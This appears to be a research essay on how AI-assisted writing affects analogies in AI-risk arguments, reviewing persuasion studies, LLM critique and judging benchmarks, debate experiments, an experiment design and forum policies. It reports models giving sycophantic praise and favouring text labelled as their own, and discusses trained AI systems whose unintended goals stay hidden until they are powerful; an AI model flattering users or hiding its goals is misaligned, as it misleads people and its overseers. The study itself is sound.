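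The experiment can't show that the nuclear comparison persuades readers, because the comparison was one remark among several pages of warnings and nobody read the same packet without it. The factual claims, the amount of bad news or the authority of the articles could account for the whole change. The remark was only that AI may become as powerful as nuclear weapons, whereas Hinton used his comparison to argue for cooperation.

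The change is also less certain than the Bayes factors suggest. The researchers compared the Doomsday readers' answers with the same readers' earlier answers, not with those of a group who had read something else. The questions about safety testing were different before and after and came in a fixed order, so they could account for some of the change. The result about society is more solid because the researchers asked the same question both times. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the claim at the centre of most arguments from evolution.

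The researchers suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. This agrees with the experiments on AI persuasion, where the amount of information explained more than firm wording did. In analogies, though, substance is hard to separate from style. A reader who accepts that "training follows the same logic as evolution" has accepted a substantive claim about what training produces, even though the sentence looks like a choice of phrasing.

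### The comparisons people already hold

Readers come to these texts with comparisons of their own. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of the answers into 20 groups. The most common were search engines (9%), brains (10%) and tools such as calculators (10%). Only 2% chose animals, but some of those comparisons would fit the debate over AI risk. One person compared AI to a tame wolf, and another to a dog that might suddenly bite.

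Over the period, people grew more likely to compare AI to a human, such as a teacher, friend or assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer or a search engine. The metaphors also helped to predict how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to use it in future. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust and 10% in willingness. When Cheng and colleagues added the metaphors and the attitudes they implied, those figures rose to 21% and 18%. People who compared AI to a thief tended to trust it less, while those who compared it to a god or a brain tended to trust it more.

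The survey gives no more reason to think that the metaphors change people's trust than that trust influences which metaphors they choose. Somebody who already thinks AI companies steal artists' work will naturally call AI a thief. Something else, such as having lost work to a chatbot, could also influence both trust and choice of metaphor. People were describing AI in their own words, so the survey can't show what happens when they read somebody else's comparison.

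This suggests that readers will come to the same analogy with very different pictures of AI. A person who thinks of AI as a calculator has to give up that picture before the chimpanzee comparison seems relevant, while the person who wrote about the tame wolf has much less to change. An average shift in agreement could therefore hide a large effect on some readers and none on others.

### When a comparison is likely to mislead

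Readers can believe a false inference about an unfamiliar subject for a long time, because they have little to check it against. If they misremember the inference as a fact they read, they have even less reason to question it.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky cite earlier research in which people reasoned differently about electricity depending on whether they thought of it as flowing water or as a teeming crowd. For example, a 12-volt battery sends 2 amps through a 6-ohm resistor. Connecting a second, identical resistor beside the first gives the current two routes, and the total rises to 4 amps. Somebody who pictures a resistor as a blockage in a pipe may expect two blockages to let less through, while somebody who pictures a crowd leaving through a gate can see that a second gate beside the first will let more people out.

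The water comparison is more helpful for batteries. Two batteries connected end to end give twice the voltage, just as two pumps in a row give twice the pressure, but the crowd has no obvious counterpart to a battery. A learner who knows both comparisons will notice when they disagree and can work out why, a warning that is missing for someone who knows only the water comparison. Two pipes side by side do carry more water than one, so the water comparison was not at fault. The learner drew the wrong inference from it, and a teacher could have stated the right one in a sentence.

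Prohibition has misled people in a similar way. In a report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, Caulkins (2025) examines how governments have relaxed bans on many things, including commercial sex. Caulkins lists several myths that are easy to believe after looking at only one kind of ban, such as the belief that prohibitions necessarily create violent illegal markets. Blanchette and Dunbar's students took a similar idea from alcohol prohibition and remembered reading it about marijuana. They may have been right about marijuana, but a single example gave them no way to tell a feature of the alcohol ban from a feature of bans in general.

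A comparison can also narrow what people think of doing. Thibodeau and Boroditsky recount a case from the criminal justice scholar Kelling, in which a man raped 11 girls over 15 months. The police had information that could have prevented some of the attacks if shared with the community, but they kept it secret to set traps. Kelling argued that they had come to see themselves as hunters and neglected their duty to protect people. That is one scholar's interpretation, and police might keep such information secret without thinking of hunting. Still, it illustrates a real danger. People can act on an inference such as "hunters don't warn the neighbours" without anyone stating it, and others are unlikely to challenge an inference they haven't heard.

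Reading widely should help if the essays use different comparisons. Someone who reads ten essays about AI risk that all rely on an analogy to evolution has seen only one comparison, and this is more likely because models suggest similar analogies.

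## Using a model to attack the analogy, then revising

A writer or reader who knows only one comparison for AI has no other to check it against. A language model can supply a second one in seconds. It can also list the differences between the two cases being compared, or restate the argument without the comparison. It can do this as easily for a sceptic's comparison to a toaster as for a worried writer's comparison to a chimpanzee.

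Asking a model to attack an analogy and then revising it is the best reply to the worry that AI help makes analogies too persuasive. Few writers have a colleague who will attack every draft, and friends who share their views on AI tend to miss the same weaknesses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paragraph written without AI help moves readers 5.0 points when informed judges think 2.0 would be right. The writer asks a model for objections and revises. The new version moves readers 3.0 points, and the judges now think 2.5 would be right because the argument is better.

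G = (3.0 − 5.0) − (2.5 − 2.0) = −2.5

The unwarranted gain is negative because the model helped remove most of an excess that the writer had created alone. In practice, this result depends on how good the model's criticism is and what the writer does with it.

### How well models criticise arguments

Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, tested 11 models on writing questions that could undermine an argument. If somebody says you don't need sunscreen today because they went without it yesterday and were fine, useful questions would be whether the weather is the same today and whether your skin is like theirs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 57% of its questions useful, compared with 54% for both o4-mini and GPT-4o. The other questions were often too general, brought in ideas that weren't in the text, or only tested reading comprehension.

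Newer models probably write better questions. The models tested were much worse at recognising a useful question than at writing one. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two smaller models sorted the questions, their agreement with human judges was never above 0.1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Careful prompting may help. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the winning entry in a contest on the same task. One prompt named the type of argument and the standard questions for that type, and a second told the model to act as a very strict judge and pick the best three questions.

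Models can also spot some faulty analogies. In *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025), nine models correctly labelled an average of 82% of false analogies. However, the test sentences were closer to jokes than to real arguments. One example was that kidneys should grow up because the word "kidney" contains "kid". The models also labelled some sound sentences as fallacious. For example, Claude 3.7 with extended reasoning objected to the advice that beginners should start on a flat board.

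In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) suggest why this happens. They produced sound arguments that each follow the pattern of a common fallacy. For example, citing a climatologist about the climate follows the same pattern as citing a talk-show host.

| Model | Ordinary comments wrongly flagged | Sound arguments with a fallacy's pattern wrongly flagged |
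|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

These rates depend heavily on the prompt. When Singh and colleagues asked only whether an argument was fallacious, without asking for the type, both Claude models flagged the sound lookalikes less often than the ordinary comments. All three models were better at recognising which pattern an argument used than whether it used the pattern badly. If this extends to analogies, a model asked to find a false analogy may report one just because the paragraph contains an analogy.

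Asking for a specific objection is therefore safer than asking for a verdict, and may also improve the verdict. *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (Jeong, Jang and Park, 2025) found that GPT and Llama models detected fallacies better when the prompt included counterarguments, explanations and the argument's goal. These additions raised the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to 0.60.

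Scores for overall quality are less useful. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), the best correlation between model and human rankings of arguments was 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the statistic. Experts also disagree with each other. Two law graduates in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) agreed on which argument was more persuasive in only 100 of 180 pairs, where about 90 matches would be expected by chance.

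A recent model does better on research ideas. *InsightPro* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's ratings correlated with those of human experts at 0.59, about as well as the experts' ratings correlated with one another (0.57). The exception was soundness, the quality closest to warrant, on which the experts also agreed least. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports a similar weakness in an older model, GPT-4o, which graded legal exam answers written by other models. GPT-4o's marks for style were similar to a human committee's, but it largely overlooked the logical weaknesses that the committee found.

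### Hiding who wrote the draft

A model comparing two drafts may also favour AI-written text, whichever model wrote it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same things. All five preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, choosing them between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models showed no detectable extra preference for their own text. Asking a different company's model to compare a draft with its AI-polished version may therefore not remove the bias towards the polished one.

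Telling the model who wrote the text can also change its judgement. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rate sets of story ingredients from 1 to 7. Once the analysis allowed for quality and each model's harshness, the models didn't favour their own unlabelled sets. But they rated a set 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another language model's, whether or not the label was true. They also rated research proposals higher overall when the proposals were labelled as their own.

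The writer should therefore ask for criticism in a fresh session, without saying who wrote the paragraph or which side they favour, because the model may otherwise flatter them. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found excessive praise in 53.9% of GPT-5.4's replies about moral reasoning and 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Claude's rate was only 1.3% on economics questions with a right answer, but an argument about AI risk is more like the moral questions.

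### One adviser or two

Better criticism helps only if it improves the writer's judgement. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people judge factual claims after reading arguments from AI. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 correctly 63.2% of the time before reading a debate between two AI systems and 70.1% afterwards. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer reduced the accuracy of people with mainstream views from 63.4% to 55.9%.

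Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found something similar on ten scientific and technological topics, including supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, and participants chose the one they believed. The participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

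The improvement is real but modest. The people who saw a debate started out less accurate than a coin toss, and they didn't clearly improve on related questions the debate hadn't covered. Carro and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which debate didn't consistently help when the debaters knew nothing the judge didn't.

A writer also cannot leave the decision to a model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

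A writer who asks a model only for reasons why an analogy fails gets one-sided advice. It is better to ask for the strongest objection and the strongest reply, then decide between them. Unlike the people in these experiments, the writer can't look up the right answer afterwards, so a convincing objection deserves as much suspicion as a convincing analogy.

The form of the criticism may matter too. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people identified flawed statements more accurately when AI feedback came as questions than when it explained the flaw. Revising more doesn't necessarily improve the text, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), writers added an average of 14.7 words after objective AI feedback and 6.7 after mildly flattering feedback, but the quality of their final texts didn't detectably differ.

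### Marking the additions and removing the comparison

The following procedure checks one text in five steps. The examples use the invented pair of paragraphs about evolution.

The first step is to put the polished text beside the writer's notes or draft and mark every correspondence the model added and every hedge it dropped. The earlier line-by-line comparison of the two paragraphs shows most of these changes. Another change is that the phrase "a powerful optimiser" puts both processes in one category, which the draft never did.

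This step fails if the writer has come to think of the model's additions as their own. The sign is a familiar-sounding claim that the writer can't trace to anything they read or worked out before using the model. A writer without notes can set the text aside and write down what they believe and why, but those beliefs may already include the model's suggestions.

The second step is to restate the argument literally, without comparisons to evolution, humans or anything else. A model can do this quickly. The writer then labels each claim.

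| Claim about AI training | Status |
|---|---|
| Developers reward the behaviour they want | Known |
| Different goals can earn the same reward | Known to be possible |
| A trained system may have a goal its developers didn't intend | Follows, as a possibility |
| The mismatch stays hidden while the system is weak | Supposed |
| Its goals and its developers' aims diverge once it is powerful | Supposed |

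The last sentence of the polished paragraph, about what powerful optimisers do, does not belong in the table because only the story of evolution supported it. The first three claims still hold without the story, and they are enough to give developers a reason to test trained systems.

A model may leave part of the comparison in the "literal" version. Words such as "drives" and "selects for" are a warning sign because they can carry over assumptions about animals. The model may also repair the argument by adding a new reason, which the writer can spot by looking for a claim that is in neither the notes nor the polished text. The new reason may be good, but the writer has to check it separately.

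### Trying a rival source

The third step is to replace the source with one that fits equally well and supports a different conclusion. Dog breeding works here:

> Breeders chose the sheepdogs that herded best and got dogs that want to herd. Developers likewise train AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, so they get systems that want to behave that way.

The breeding paragraph is as fluent as the polished paragraph and concludes nearly the opposite. Each part of the evolution comparison has a counterpart in it, so "follows the same logic" can't support either conclusion. The breeding paragraph is also too strong, since some sheepdogs try to herd children, which breeders didn't intend.

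A model may offer a rival analogy that is too weak, such as a toaster, which makes the original look good by comparison. The writer can catch this by filling in the table of pairings for both analogies. If the rival has blanks where the original has entries, it is too weak to be a fair test.

A rival analogy can also resemble a case on the surface but differ in how it works. Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, give the example of a drone maker that plans to charge customers by the flight hour. Selling printers and ink is only superficially similar. Both businesses combine equipment with repeated payments, but a printer company makes its money on the ink, while the drone maker would have to pay for upkeep itself. Rolls-Royce is a closer match because it keeps ownership of its jet engines and charges for the hours they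 run.

Puranam and colleagues gave 199 master's students and GPT-4 two problems and two stories, each of which could help with only one of the problems. GPT-4 rarely missed a relevant analogy but often used the wrong story, while the students did the opposite. The researchers suggest letting the model propose analogies and having people judge them. Newer models may be better judges than GPT-4, but dividing the work this way still makes sense when nobody can check the answer. The writer should also check the facts in the rival analogy, since Shao and colleagues found errors in nearly half of GPT-4o's science analogies.

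### Asking for the most damaging difference

For the fourth step, the writer opens a fresh session, pastes in the paragraph and adds a request like this one:

> This argument compares biological evolution with AI training. Which difference between them would most weaken its conclusion? Name the step that fails if the difference matters, and the evidence that would settle whether it does. Then give the best reply to the objection.

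Asking the model for one difference discourages a long list of trivial ones. Evolution is slow and uses DNA, for example, but the inference about unintended goals would be no weaker if evolution were fast and ran on silicon. Asking the model to name the step in the argument that fails exposes trivial differences, because no step depends on them.

The opposite problem is an objection that would defeat any analogy, such as "AI systems are not living things, so evolution tells us nothing about them." To test for this, the writer can give the model an analogy they know to be sound, such as the one between a narrow pipe and an electrical resistor. If the model rejects that analogy just as firmly, its objection is little reason to doubt the evolution analogy.

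A good objection to the polished paragraph would be that developers can test the system on tasks where the two goals lead to different behavior, which weakens the claim that a mismatch stays hidden. The first step would have revealed much the same point, because the model deleted it from the draft. The best reply is that somebody has to think of the test. Neither the objection nor the reply shows how often tests will succeed, so the argument can't support a forecast.

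### The revised paragraph

The last step is to state the conclusion at the level the comparison supports, which here is that a mismatch is possible and worth testing for. One way of writing the result is:

> Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but it produced people who use contraception. I think AI training could go wrong in a similar way, because two different goals can lead to the same behaviour on every training task. Unlike evolution, developers can stop partway and test a system on new tasks where the goals would lead to different behaviour. Dog breeders could check their results too, and they mostly got the dogs they wanted. But a test helps only if somebody thinks of it, and some mismatches might not show until a system has options it lacked in training. So I treat the evolution analogy as a reason to test what goals a trained system has, but not as an estimate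 of how likely a bad outcome is.

The paragraph keeps the model's most useful addition, the idea that a mismatch could go unnoticed, but presents it as a possibility. It also explains why the mismatch might arise, which the person's first draft didn't. Both changes improve on the draft's argument, so using the model was worthwhile.

This step most often goes wrong when the model adds only a token objection. Asked to "acknowledge the limits of the comparison", a model may add that evolution is an imperfect guide but leave the general law about optimisers unchanged. If readers then find the paragraph fairer and trust it more, the objection has increased the unwarranted gain, because the paragraph still claims just as much as before. The writer can test for this by deleting the objection and asking whether the conclusion would have to change. In the revised paragraph it would, because the sentences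 about testing and dog breeders are part of the writer's reason for not making a forecast.

The revised version is 132 words, 50% longer than the polished one. A writer with less space could drop both animals and say that two different goals can lead to the same behaviour on every training task, so developers should test systems in situations where those goals would lead to different behaviour. This would omit the evidence that something like this has really happened, but it would leave readers no analogy to overextend.

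### Should every analogy have a rival?

In the debate over Matthew Barnett's complaint about chimpanzee and golden retriever analogies, someone suggested that writers pair every analogy with a plausible alternative, then explain which fits better or where AI falls between them.

When a writer compares an AI system to both a golden retriever and a chimpanzee, the valuable part is the explanation of why it resembles one more than the other. That explanation requires a claim about how training works, which readers can dispute directly. The pair also lets readers see that the writer had a choice of analogies, which they can't see from a single polished comparison.

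Pairing an analogy with a rival also has risks. The writer chooses the rival, and a model can produce a weak one on request, so the pair may only make the favoured analogy look stronger. Readers may also assume that the truth lies halfway between the two, though AI could be unlike both. People sometimes remember inferences from an analogy as facts they read, so a second analogy gives them more inferences to misremember in this way.

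Requiring a rival for every analogy would therefore be too strict. Wiener's enchanted broom only illustrates a point he had argued for separately, so a rival analogy in which the broom works as intended would add nothing. A rival is most useful when the argument depends on the comparison, and especially when readers might take the comparison as evidence of how likely something is. Ideally, someone who disagrees with the writer would choose the rival.

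## An experiment that would measure the effect

An experiment could test whether AI help makes weak analogies about AI risk more persuasive in general. People would write from assigned comparisons, informed judges would rate the comparisons, and other people would read the resulting texts. Checking one paragraph can show what a model added to it, but not this general effect.

### The writers' task

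Each writer gets a claim, a source and a table of pairings, and drafts a paragraph. The claim might be that a trained AI system could pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. Some writers support it with a comparison to evolution, which would probably count as strong for such a modest claim. Others use a comparison to a river that bursts its banks, which is weak because nothing in a river corresponds to a goal. Both groups have to argue for the same claim, or one comparison might persuade readers more only because its claim was easier to believe.

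The writer revises the draft alone for ten minutes, then goes back to the original draft and revises it with a model for ten minutes. Without the solo revision, the assisted version might be better only because the writer had spent more time on it. Both versions come from the same person, as in Röttger and colleagues' study, so differences in skill between writers largely cancel out.

Half the claims should express worry about AI and half should be reassuring. One reassuring claim is that developers can get the behaviour they train for, which a writer could support with an analogy to sheepdogs or to a toaster. If every claim expressed worry, a model biased towards worried claims might improve the arguments more than it would improve reassuring ones, and researchers couldn't tell this from a general effect of AI help.

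The experiment assigns the comparison, so nobody searches through dozens for the one that fits best. It would therefore measure the effect of AI drafting but not any unwarranted gain from easy searching.

### Why four groups

Comparing assisted paragraphs with unaided ones would show whether AI help makes analogies more persuasive, but not whether it helps weak analogies as much as strong ones. Testing for that difference requires four groups of paragraphs: strong unaided, strong assisted, weak unaided and weak assisted. The table shows three possible results, using invented average shifts in readers' agreement.

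| Pattern | Strong analogies, unaided → assisted | Weak analogies, unaided → assisted | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 4.0 → 5.4 | 2.0 → 3.4 | Better prose helps any comparison, whatever its quality |
| Larger gain for weak analogies | 4.0 → 4.5 | 2.0 → 3.9 | The model hides weaknesses or repairs them |
| Larger gain for strong analogies | 4.0 → 5.9 | 2.0 → 2.5 | The model makes good reasons easier to see |

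These patterns alone don't show whether the gain is unwarranted. If the model repairs a weak analogy so well that its warrant also rises by 1.9 points, the larger gain for weak analogies is harmless. If both groups gain 1.4 points but the judges think the model improved neither argument, the gains are unwarranted in both groups.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used the same logic but varied truth instead of warrant. People took a quiz while a partner, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued in a chat for the right or the wrong answer.

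| Answer the partner argued for | Chose it with a human partner | Chose it with Claude | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 85.1% | 88.6% | 3.5 points |
| Wrong | 35.4% | 45.7% | 10.3 points |

Claude's advantage was about three times as large when it argued for the wrong answer. When human partners argued for the right answer, 85% of people already chose it, so Claude had little room to do better. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had a clear advantage over the earlier human partners only when it argued for wrong answers, by 6.5 points. An experiment on analogies could reduce the problem of limited room by using claims that most readers initially rate near the middle of the scale.

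### The same argument without the comparison

AI help may make an argument by analogy more persuasive by improving the prose rather than the comparison. To test this, an editor who wrote neither the assisted nor the unassisted version makes a literal version of each by removing the comparison and leaving the other reasons and the hedges unchanged. If AI help adds 1.4 points to both the literal and the analogical versions, the prose is probably responsible. If it adds more to the analogical versions, the model is probably changing the comparison itself.

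*Boosting Analogical Arguments* (Bohan and Keane, 2005) compared literal and analogical arguments of different quality, though without AI. One literal argument for the claim that e-books will replace most books was that e-books are more accessible to people online. The matching analogical argument was the same point about MP3s and CDs. Students rated how convincing each argument was from 1 to 7, regardless of their own opinion.

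| | Good argument | Bad argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 4.66 | 3.55 | 1.11 |
| Analogical | 3.81 | 3.35 | 0.46 |

The students preferred literal arguments overall, and the quality of an argument had less effect on how convincing they found it when it was an analogy. Analogies may make good and bad reasons harder to tell apart. But Bohan and Keane made each analogy by translating a literal argument, which can turn a good reason into a poor analogy. They also asked how convincing the arguments were but didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

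Removing a comparison can remove evidence too, so the judges would have to rate the warrant of the literal versions separately.

### Rating warrant from a bare list

Researchers who study persuasion often call an argument strong because people in a pretest responded well to it. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) relays the objection that this makes strong arguments persuasive by definition. It also describes the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's proposal to judge quality by an independent standard. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* shows that, without such a standard, published studies have used some "weak" arguments that differed from the strong ones only in mentioning less attractive consequences, which doesn't make their reasoning worse.

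Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens (2012), in *Arguing about desirable consequences*, did use independent standards. They supported 30 claims with arguments from analogy, authority or consequences, and altered the arguments to break argumentation theory's rules for each type. The 235 participants, who had no training in the theory, responded to most but not all of the violations. So readers have some protection against bad arguments, and an experiment could test whether AI help weakens it.

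For analogies about AI, the judges should never see the paragraphs, because good prose might influence them too. Instead, two research assistants who don't know how each paragraph was written reduce it to a list of its pairings, any acknowledged differences, any other reasons for its conclusion and how firmly that conclusion is worded. For the invented pair of paragraphs about evolution, only the draft's list would include a difference. The judges then estimate how many points each list should move a reader who starts at 50.

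Asking readers how strong an argument seems is no substitute for this, because an argument that hides its weaknesses well would also seem strong. *An exploratory test of an intuitive evaluation method of perceived argument strength* (Hornikx, Weerman and Hoeken, 2022) did find that answers to a standard set of questions about perceived strength reflected differences in argument quality and predicted whether people accepted a claim.

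### Judges who disagree

Half the judges should be people who think an AI catastrophe is fairly likely, and half should be people who think it very unlikely. Their opinions will affect their ratings even if they try to be fair. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014), people judged the same study to be sound when its result agreed with their beliefs and rated it poorly when it didn't. In a second experiment by Bohan and Keane, students' agreement with a claim correlated at 0.42 with their rating of the argument for it, although they had been told to be objective. Bohan and Keane thought this correlation too low to matter, but it seems high enough to be a problem for an experiment that relies on judges to set their beliefs aside.

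Some of the disagreement between judges cancels out when each judge's estimate for the unaided version is subtracted from their estimate for the assisted one. Suppose a worried judge thinks the unaided version of an argument should move readers 4.0 points and the assisted version 4.5, while a sceptical judge says 1.0 and 1.5. Both think the model added 0.5 points of warrant, which is the only judgement needed to calculate G. They would still disagree about whether the published version is too persuasive.

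G is harder to interpret when the judges disagree about how much warrant the model added. A judge who is worried about AI risk might think that a sentence about mismatches staying hidden adds 2.0 points of warrant, while a sceptic might think it adds none. If readers move 1.4 points further, G is −0.6 by the worried judge's ratings and 1.4 by the sceptic's. Averaging the two would hide the disagreement, so researchers should report G separately for each group of judges. If G is positive by both sets of ratings, the result is hard to dismiss as one side's opinion.

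The judges should also rate the original tables of pairings before anybody writes, and researchers should call a comparison strong or weak only if both camps rate it that way. This rule might exclude the use of evolution that people dispute most, as an argument that disaster is likely. Researchers could put that argument in a separate group of disputed comparisons.

### How many readers it would take

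Röttger and colleagues found that AI help made short political paragraphs 1.4 points more persuasive, so an experiment on analogies should be able to detect an effect of that size. Suppose the shifts in individual readers' agreement have a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points. To detect a difference d between two groups, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ d²

readers. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With these numbers,

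n = 2 × 7.84 × 225 ÷ 1.96 = 1,800

or 3,600 readers in total. This is enough to show that AI help makes analogies more persuasive, but not that it helps weak ones more. For that, researchers have to compare two gains, each of which is already a difference between two averages. Four averages are now uncertain instead of two, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4:

n = 4 × 7.84 × 225 ÷ 1.96 = 3,600

With four groups, the total is 14,400. Simonsohn (2014), in *RCode validating 2n rule*, checked this doubling of each group by simulation.

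The difference between the gains may well be smaller than 1.4 points. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) suggests assuming that the difference is half the size of the main effect. To detect a difference of 0.7 points, the experiment would need 14,400 readers per group, or 57,600 in total, 16 times the original 3,600. But as *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains, the required sample size depends on the pattern of effects. If AI help made weak analogies 1.4 points more persuasive and strong ones 1.4 points less, the gains would differ by 2.8 points and 900 readers per group would be enough.

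These figures already assume that readers give their opinion both before and after reading. If their answers at any one time have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the correlation between the two answers is 0.82, then

SD of shifts = 25 × √(2 × (1 − 0.82)) = 15

Without the first question, researchers would have to use the 25, and each of the four groups would need 10,000 readers instead of 3,600.

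Asking twice might make people stick to their first answer. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found little sign of this in six studies. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six experiments on each of three samples, with 13,163 Americans in all. Repeating the question made the effect smaller in 16 of the 18 comparisons, but Jordan and colleagues still recommend doing so in most cases because the gain in precision is large. If all the effects on analogies shrank by a fifth, the experiment would need just over one and a half times as many readers, still far fewer than without the first question.

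Each person can also read several paragraphs. Röttger and colleagues gave every reader one paragraph from each of their four groups, all on different topics, and one on something irrelevant, such as coral reefs, to measure how much answers change without a relevant paragraph. With the same arrangement, 3,600 people could supply the 14,400 readings. If people whose answers change a lot after one paragraph also tend to change their answers a lot after others, comparing the changes within each person reduces the number of people needed. With a correlation of 0.2 between those changes, 2,880 people would be enough.

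Including literal versions of the arguments further increases the number of readings needed. To test whether AI help gives weak analogies an advantage that it doesn't give weak literal arguments, researchers have to compare eight averages, so each of the eight groups needs 7,200 readings.

### Enough writers as well as readers

The experiment needs many different paragraphs, because even thousands of readers can't make up for having too few. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, retested a well-known 2008 result that irrelevant neuroscience makes bad explanations of psychological findings more satisfying to non-experts. Their question is similar to whether good prose helps weak analogies most. With 430 people and 18 findings, they found no clear evidence that the effect of the neuroscience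 depended on the quality of the explanation. Ratings varied about as much from one finding to another as between good and bad explanations, so a study with only a few findings could easily have given a misleading answer.

Writers will vary too. If the true effect of AI help differs between writers with a standard deviation of s, and m writers work on each strength of analogy, the smallest difference between gains that the experiment can reliably detect is about

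2.8 × √(4 × SD² ÷ n + 2 × s² ÷ m)

Suppose s is 3 points. With 20 writers for each strength, the result can't go below 2.7 points, however many people read the paragraphs. With 200 writers for each strength and 3,600 readings in each group, the result is 1.6 points.

### New models and later memories

By the time researchers publish, most writers will be using a newer model. Röttger and colleagues tested persuasion about a year after the models had written the paragraphs. Researchers can't avoid this delay, but they can make the experiment easy to repeat by keeping the writers' drafts, the instructions to the model and the questions for readers. When a new model comes out, they can give it the same drafts and test its paragraphs alongside some of the old ones. If the old paragraphs still have the same effect, any difference between the new and old results probably comes from the model and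 not from a change in public opinion about AI. To avoid recruiting writers again, they could compare unedited paragraphs from the old and new models.

Measuring agreement straight after reading also misses the inferences that people later remember as facts. A week later, researchers could give readers a recognition test like Blanchette and Dunbar's, with a list that mixes the paragraph's sentences with inferences it never states. People may claim to have read an inference because it sounds familiar, so readers of the literal version would see the same list. If 25% of those readers wrongly recognised a typical inference, detecting a rise to 30% among readers of the analogy would take about 1,250 people in each group. Researchers would have to recruit more, since some people won't come back for the test.

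## What forums, editors and advocates can ask for

Forums and editors have to decide now what to accept, without waiting for an experiment that needs 14,400 readings. Several places where people argue about AI risk rewrote their rules on AI-assisted text in 2026. The new rules mostly concern who wrote the words. They hardly address where a comparison came from or what it supports, which also matter for an argument by analogy.

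### The rules now

In March 2025, LessWrong, a discussion site that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, adopted its first policy on writing with language models. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* required established users who wrote with a model to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and leave out anything they couldn't verify. The polished paragraph about evolution would have met the time requirement with less than two minutes of work. But it should have failed the second requirement, because nobody can yet verify what happens once an AI system is powerful enough to reshape its surroundings.

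By mid-March 2026 a stricter rule had replaced this one. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* requires any text that a model wrote or substantially edited to go in a block that names the model, even if a person revised it afterwards. Text that a model only lightly edited needs no block. A moderator put the boundary somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. Software rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector.

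The moderators' reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. If a reader asks why the writer is so confident of something, the writer shouldn't have to reply that they never wrote that sentence and, on rereading it, aren't confident at all. A writer who let "follows the same logic" through would have to give that reply.

However, writers don't need to label facts, arguments and examples they found with a model's help if they put them in their own words. A writer could ask a model for twenty comparisons, keep one and describe it without telling anyone. One commenter objected that knowing about this kind of help is "way more important" than knowing who wrote the words. The commenter has a point about analogies, because an analogy is weaker evidence when it was easy to find, even if the model wrote none of the text.

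The LessWrong team also runs the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for established researchers. Its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, dates from 2021 and has no rule on AI writing. The two sites share a database, and the forum's posts also appear on LessWrong, so LessWrong's rule presumably covers them.

The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. On 7 May, *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) required writers to disclose AI-written text at the top of a post. The forum dropped the requirement on 3 July. Some writers had been disclosing help that didn't need disclosing, while others added notes to low-effort AI text claiming they had substantially edited it. Pangram, a commercial detector, now scans every post, and the site labels the post as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or leaves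 it unlabelled.

The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a small amount of AI text would get no label. This is a sensible way to avoid false accusations, but it works badly for analogies. An 88-word paragraph containing the whole comparison is about 4% of a 2,000-word post, so it could come straight from a model without triggering a label, whereas LessWrong would require it to be in a block.

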